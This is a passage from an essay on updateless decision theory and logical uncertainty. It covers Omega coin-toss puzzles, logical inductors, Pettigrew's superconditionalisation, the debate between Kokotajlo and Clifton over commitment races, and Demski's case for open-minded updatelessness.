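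In this version, Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads and pays $100 on tails to those who would have paid on heads. The coin is biased, and at first every bias is equally likely. Omega lets you watch several practice tosses before the one that counts. What you should do with this evidence depends on how Omega works out what you would have done:

- Omega might consider only what you would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. You should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
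- Omega might consider how likely you would have been to pay across all the practice tosses you could have seen. You should then ignore the ones you saw and pay, as if the coin were fair.

You should use exactly the information that Omega holds fixed. Demski and colleagues suggest that an agent should treat the results of its own reasoning the same way, acting as if it had updated on them whenever doing so helps it.

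This standard suits Alice better than a general rule about logical facts. If a normal predictor knows she has reached a price of 0.30 and responds only to what she would do at that price, she should use the 0.30 and swerve. If the predictor can't tell which price she will reach, it has to respond to how often she would swerve overall. Swerving at 0.30 might then lead it to dare more often even when her price is 0.005, and she has to count that loss against swerving. If the loss is large enough, she should stay with the policy that looked best on day 10.

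Demski and colleagues haven't found a way to build this standard into a logical inductor. An updateless agent needs a list of the observations it might make, so it can choose a response to each. When the agent learns by reasoning, it isn't clear what would count as an observation, because its beliefs change in ways that no single sentence describes. If each day's complete list of prices counts as an observation, the inductor has no price today for tomorrow's observation, because a sentence that states every price on tomorrow's list is much longer than any sentence on today's list.

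Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way around this in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. He adds probabilities for the very long sentences, chosen so that every change from one day to the next is an ordinary Bayesian update on the sentence "tomorrow's price list is Q". If this worked, coming to think of crazy predictors would be an observation, and Alice could have a policy for it. But an inductor can meet Eisenstat's conditions by giving probability 1 to its prices staying the same. Any change would then be an update on a sentence with probability 0, which conditionalisation doesn't allow. Demski and colleagues think further conditions would help, but they have only conjectures about which ones.

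### Worlds the agent has not ruled out

Macé and colleagues list logical uncertainty and logical unawareness among the problems they haven't solved, and suggest that Pettigrew's framework for logical ignorance might help. Pettigrew builds on Hacking's idea that the worlds that count are the personally possible ones, meaning those a person hasn't yet ruled out.

Suppose you have credences in three sentences, A, B and C, and haven't noticed that C is the sentence "A or B". There are eight ways of making the three sentences true or false, and all eight are personally possible for you. When you notice what C says, you rule out four of them. Suppose you then work out that A and B can't both be true. You rule out one more world and rescale the weights of the others:

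| A | B | A or B | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2/12 | ruled out |
| true | false | true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| false | true | true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| false | false | false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Your credence in A falls from 1/4 to 1/10, and your credence in B falls from 2/3 to 3/5. This is like conditionalisation, except that you needn't have had a credence in any sentence that states what you learned. Pettigrew calls the rule superconditionalisation and supports it with arguments about sure losses and accuracy. *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona 2023) extends it to people who come to accept something false, which matters for agents that make mistakes in their reasoning.

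The framework gives an updateless agent a clear way to be updateless about logic. The agent remembers the weights it gave to worlds before it ruled them out, and uses those weights to choose its policy. Before calculating the digit of pi, you had one set of worlds where it was even and another where it was odd, each with a total weight of 1/2. You can keep using those weights after you see the proof, and so pay Omega.

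But it is less helpful for Alice, because thinking of a new hypothesis adds worlds, whereas reasoning rules them out. Pettigrew notes that giving a person a new sentence to consider enlarges the set of worlds that are personally possible for them. Suppose Alice had considered only whether the predictor would dare. When she thinks of crazy predictors, the world in which it dares splits into one with a crazy predictor and one with a normal predictor. Her old weights don't determine how to divide the original world's weight between the two. The framework therefore treats finding the digit of pi as a logical discovery but, like the language-based account, treats conceiving of a crazy predictor as something different.

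Pettigrew also explains when people ought to reason more, using a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. The theorem implies that you should never expect free information to make your decisions worse, so you should keep reasoning as long as the expected benefit outweighs the effort. This is good advice for someone filling in a truth table, but it can fail when other agents respond to what you will know. Alice could calculate the predictor's move for free and still be worse off, because the predictor would foresee that she would use the result. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a version of Good's theorem that allows for this, in which information never has negative value as long as the predictor holds it fixed.

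### Whether the race starts again

In the comments on Macé and colleagues' post, Kokotajlo objected that open-minded updatelessness only moves the problem. He granted for the sake of argument that an agent can separate its observations from its reasoning, remove the observations, and reconstruct the prior it should have had. But the reconstructed prior will still change as the agent thinks of more possibilities, and other agents can influence which ones it thinks of. If an agent acts in a way nobody expected, others may revise their priors to give significant weight to agents like it, then decide they should have been committed to giving in all along. Everyone therefore still has an incentive to commit first. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that changing someone's prior is harder than changing their mind with evidence, but wanted to see how much of the problem that would solve.

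Clifton took the objection to be about logical facts. Suppose an agent becomes aware of a mathematical claim and sees a proof of it at the same moment, and Omega has made a bet on the claim. An open-minded agent should work out what credence it would have given the claim if it had been aware of the claim from the start. Clifton agreed that nobody knows how to do this, but replied that the problem affects every decision theory that uses logical priors, not just open-minded updatelessness.

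This is a fair reply if most new hypotheses aren't logical discoveries. An open-minded agent can then set a new prior over types of predictor and leave the digits of pi as an unsolved special case. But on the computational account, every new hypothesis is a logical discovery, so the agent needs a theory of logical priors whenever it thinks of one.

A later reply in the same discussion defended open-mindedness by arguing that it only gives other agents a reason to make you aware of things you would have wanted to be aware of from the beginning. That is true if you end up with the prior you should have had. But an agent that is still reasoning might reach a probability of 0.30 on the way to 0.05, and a rival who chose which considerations came up first might be able to make it act at the wrong moment.

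### Learning which prior to endorse

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that agents shouldn't be completely loyal to an early prior. He imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each time, so an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) pays forever. Demski expects many people to become uneasy by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because they will feel they are giving up money for the sake of a world that never existed.

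He also argues that updatelessness can prevent an agent from learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but a broad prior includes some strange worlds. Suppose an updateless agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to act like an ordinary, updating agent. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse to pay Omega on Earth because refusing is part of the policy the lizards reward, however much evidence it has that there are no lizards.

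One remedy is a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent is updateless relative to a prior that includes its observations up to a cut-off date, and that date keeps moving forward. So the agent can be updateless about recent events, but it eventually accepts every fact. After a while, it would stop paying for the same toss and stop worrying about lizards. Demski doesn't fully endorse this condition. An agent that follows it can expect to abandon policies it now considers best, which gives it a reason to change its decision procedure.

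Another idea is to treat the two outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain. You maximise the product of your final wealth in the two cases instead of your average wealth. In Demski's example, you have $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times. Paying twice leaves you with $300 in one case and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying five times gives 0 because you have nothing left in one case. Under this rule, you should pay twice and then stop.

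Demski's main argument concerns where an updateless AI's prior comes from. Suppose we could build such an AI with exactly our values and only had to choose its prior. We would want to give it our own, but we don't know precisely what that is. If we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and one of them would lead to disaster, we would want the AI to find out which was right and use that one, rather than give each a weight of 1/2 forever. Demski thinks we are in the same position as the AI, because we are still learning which prior to use.

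On this view, Alice may be right to replace 0.02 with 0.30. Her best attempt at a prior on day 10 was 0.02, and she had no reason to keep it once she had a better one. The computational account would add that her method had implied the better figure from the beginning, but Demski's argument doesn't require that. He describes the uncertainty as being about which beliefs we should endorse, not what we already believe, so Alice could be improving her standard for choosing a prior instead of completing an old calculation. But he doesn't give a test for distinguishing a better prior from information that she should be updateless about. He says only that some condition must separate them.

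A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes sticking to your prior about physics but learning freely about logic. The commenter expects a formal version of this rule to imply something like Eventual Learning, but has not proved it. Under this rule, Alice would use the price of 0.30 and ignore having seen the predictor dare. But if she calculated the predictor's move from its program, she would have to use the result, so a normal predictor that expected her to do this could still safely dare.
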